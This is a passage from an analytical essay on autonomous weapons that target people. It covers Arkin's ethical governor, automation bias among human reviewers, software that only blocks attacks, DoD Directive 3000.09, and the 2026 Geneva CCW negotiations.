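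He also hopes that robots could avoid confirmation bias. His example is the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The case supports his claim that people can misread good data, though a program trained on mislabelled data would have an equivalent fault.

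In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin supports a moratorium on deploying such robots until they can meet a high standard, and imagines them in narrow roles alongside soldiers, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers. He and the ICRC disagree partly about whether a machine will ever recognise protected people well enough, which research might settle. The ICRC also has ethical objections to letting machines select people, and better accuracy would not answer those.

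Restraint of this kind suggests a possible rule that an autonomous weapon could attack a person only after detecting a hostile act, such as firing at troops. It could not attack because software inferred hostile intent or membership of an armed group. The rule would exclude phone records, acquaintances and most of the patterns behind signature strikes as grounds for attack. It would also stop autonomous weapons from attacking many people whom international humanitarian law allows armies to attack, including commanders who never fire a weapon. If the rule applied only to autonomous weapons, soldiers could still attack those people on other evidence.

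Few acts are unmistakable, however. A sensor can correctly detect gunfire, for example, but it cannot establish why somebody fired. In July 2002 an American gunship attacked a wedding party in Deh Rawud, Uruzgan, killing dozens of people. American officials said that aircraft had come under anti-aircraft fire, while villagers said guests had been shooting into the air in celebration.

Waiting can also endanger everyone near the robot. Suppose a robot stands 100 metres in front of a checkpoint, and a car drives past it at 60 kilometres an hour. The car reaches the guards in six seconds. If the driver is a suicide bomber, his first unmistakable act may be the explosion, which could kill the guards and any civilians queuing there. A gunman in a market may likewise do nothing unmistakable until he shoots his first victim.

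Arkin's argument is therefore strongest where only the machine is at risk. An army could place a robot far enough forward to give a driver time to stop, and accept losing it if he turned out to be a bomber. A frightened civilian driver would be better off meeting this robot than a frightened soldier. But the army would have to treat the robot as expendable, which may be harder if it is expensive. The army could also get much of the same benefit by having the robot hold its fire and leaving the decision to a person.

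### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Requiring a person to verify each target keeps someone responsible and can bring in evidence that the software lacks. That person may still rely too much on the software's advice, a tendency called automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a usually reliable computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. Students also often followed the aid's wrong recommendations even though other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

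Trained soldiers can make similar mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the crew accepted this. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot crews had been trained to trust the software. They also had very little time, so the case is weaker evidence about reviewers who have several hours.

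In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while those with a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. Training might help, but a short introductory course could make reviewers overconfident.

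None of these studies measures how often officers reject a wrongly nominated person. An army could measure this by secretly adding known civilians to the officers' review queue, much as airport-security agencies add images of fake bombs to X-ray screens. Without such a test, a low rejection rate could mean either that the software is accurate or that officers approve almost everything.

Verification also depends on how much time reviewers have. The software in the earlier base-rate example flagged 1,089 people. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each, as one officer said he did with Lavender, would finish in about six hours. At two hours each, the list would take one person more than a year of 40-hour weeks. An army that wants real verification has to hire many more reviewers or accept fewer targets, and either choice reduces the speed it bought the software for.

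A rule requiring human approval should therefore also require that the reviewer have the original evidence, a source that does not share the software's mistakes, enough time, and the authority to refuse. If the reviewer sees only a name and a score, approval makes someone responsible for the decision but does little to protect the person named.

### Software that can only stop attacks

Armies could instead use classifiers to look for reasons not to attack. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a program that withholds lethal force if any prohibition applies and permits it only if the rules of engagement also require it. He tested it in a simulation based on a 2006 incident in which an American drone crew watched Taliban fighters at a cemetery but did not fire. The program also withheld fire, but it received the facts about the site and the people as inputs, so the test did not show that software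 could work out those facts from video.

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott (2021), in *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons*, propose a more limited system that would abort an attack if it recognised a protected sign or person, such as a red cross or a surrendering soldier. People would still decide whether to attack.

Software's mistakes usually have less serious consequences when it blocks attacks than when it starts them. Suppose soldiers propose 100 attacks, 20 of them on civilians by mistake. If software blocked 12 of those 20 and wrongly blocked four of the other 80, 84 attacks would go ahead, eight of them on civilians. The share of wrongful attacks would fall from 20 per cent to less than 10. If the same software started attacks, each civilian it mistook for a target could die.

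Soldiers would have to remember that a target is not necessarily lawful just because the software does not stop the attack. If they relied on the software and proposed 50 mistaken attacks instead of 20, it would stop 30 and let 20 through, as many as careful soldiers would make without it. Fighters could also imitate whatever makes the software stop an attack, which is the compliance paradox again. Soldiers facing an immediate threat would therefore need a way to override it, and an army would need to record each override to keep the practice from becoming routine.

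This use of classifiers has received less attention than a ban, but it addresses one of the most common failures in the record. The crews at Uruzgan and Kabul had video of children before they fired, and a program that only drew attention to possible children would not have been influenced by the belief that the vehicles were hostile.

### The argument that existing law is enough

Some governments oppose any new rules. Russia said at a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the Geneva conference that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It accepted that humans must control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. Turkey told the experts that references to human judgement should not create standards beyond existing IHL, according to another United Nations transcript.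 The United States prefers voluntary norms.

The legal case for this position is reasonable. Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires states parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. States can review a particular system and its intended use, whereas a general ban would also stop any system that turned out to be more careful than soldiers. Schmitt and Thurnher stress that IHL balances military necessity against humanity, and warn that misreading its rules would upset that balance.

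The ICRC agrees that a rigorous review should already lead to many of the limits it proposes, but considers reviews insufficient. Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, and a system that keeps learning may later behave differently and need another review. Reviews are necessary, but they cannot settle governments' disagreements about what IHL requires. A reviewer who accepts Boothby's view of persistent fighters could approve a target profile that a reviewer who follows the ICRC would reject. Since governments rarely publish their reviews, outsiders may never learn which view prevailed.

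### Rules that apply now

Armies must follow international humanitarian law, and parties to the Mine Ban Treaty may not use anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them. Most other rules on autonomy in weapons are national policies, which governments can change on their own.

The main American policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. CNAS (2023) reproduces the January 2023 version with comments by Scharre. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Some defensive systems are exempt from review if an operator supervises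 them and they attack only equipment such as incoming missiles. An autonomous weapon that selected people as targets would therefore normally need both approvals, but the directive does not ban it.

Behaviour classifiers can largely fall outside these reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), semi-autonomous weapons engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. If software recommends a man as a target and an officer approves the strike, the missile used can count as semi-autonomous, even if the officer knew only the man's score. Such weapons normally need no senior review under the directive.

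Britain's 2022 defence AI policy rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". France says it will not use fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows partly autonomous ones under human command. Neither policy specifies what behaviour would be enough to justify attacking someone.

### The negotiations in Geneva

International talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS drafted elements of a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a full draft from December, prohibits attacks on civilians with these weapons and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It does not mention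 target profiles of people, direct participation in hostilities or persons hors de combat.

The draft does include more general limits. States should restrict the types of targets and the duration, area and number of attacks, make sure they can deactivate a weapon in time, and take measures against automation bias. They should also restrict use to "military objects". The draft does not define that phrase, but if it excludes people, the limit comes close to what the ICRC wants. The ICRC evidently did not think later drafts went far enough, because in August 2026 it asked the experts to add a ban on targeting humans and a restriction to military objectives by nature (ICRC, 2026).

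The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Its description of an autonomous weapon, analysed in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results, without intervention by a human operator. The chair explained that a weapon still counts if people specify only the characteristics of its targets and it selects among whatever matches them (United Nations transcript). The description would therefore cover a weapon sent to find men digging beside roads, but not one sent against a particular group that officers had picked out themselves, so most signature strikes would probably fall outside it.

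The final text was weaker than many governments had wanted. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that in the last week the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful autonomous weapons. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall", and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. The chair's later summary to governments listed human control, risk reduction and accountability, but no rule specific to targeting people. Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

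The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count of governments in favour, though according to Jurist some of them were only open to negotiating. But the convention works by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened overnight. By two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were considering whether to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

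The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (Jurist). Under the mandate, the experts could add the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, but any one party can block it. Løvold, who openly criticises the outcome, thinks governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Supporters of the mine ban did that in 1997 and got a strong treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.
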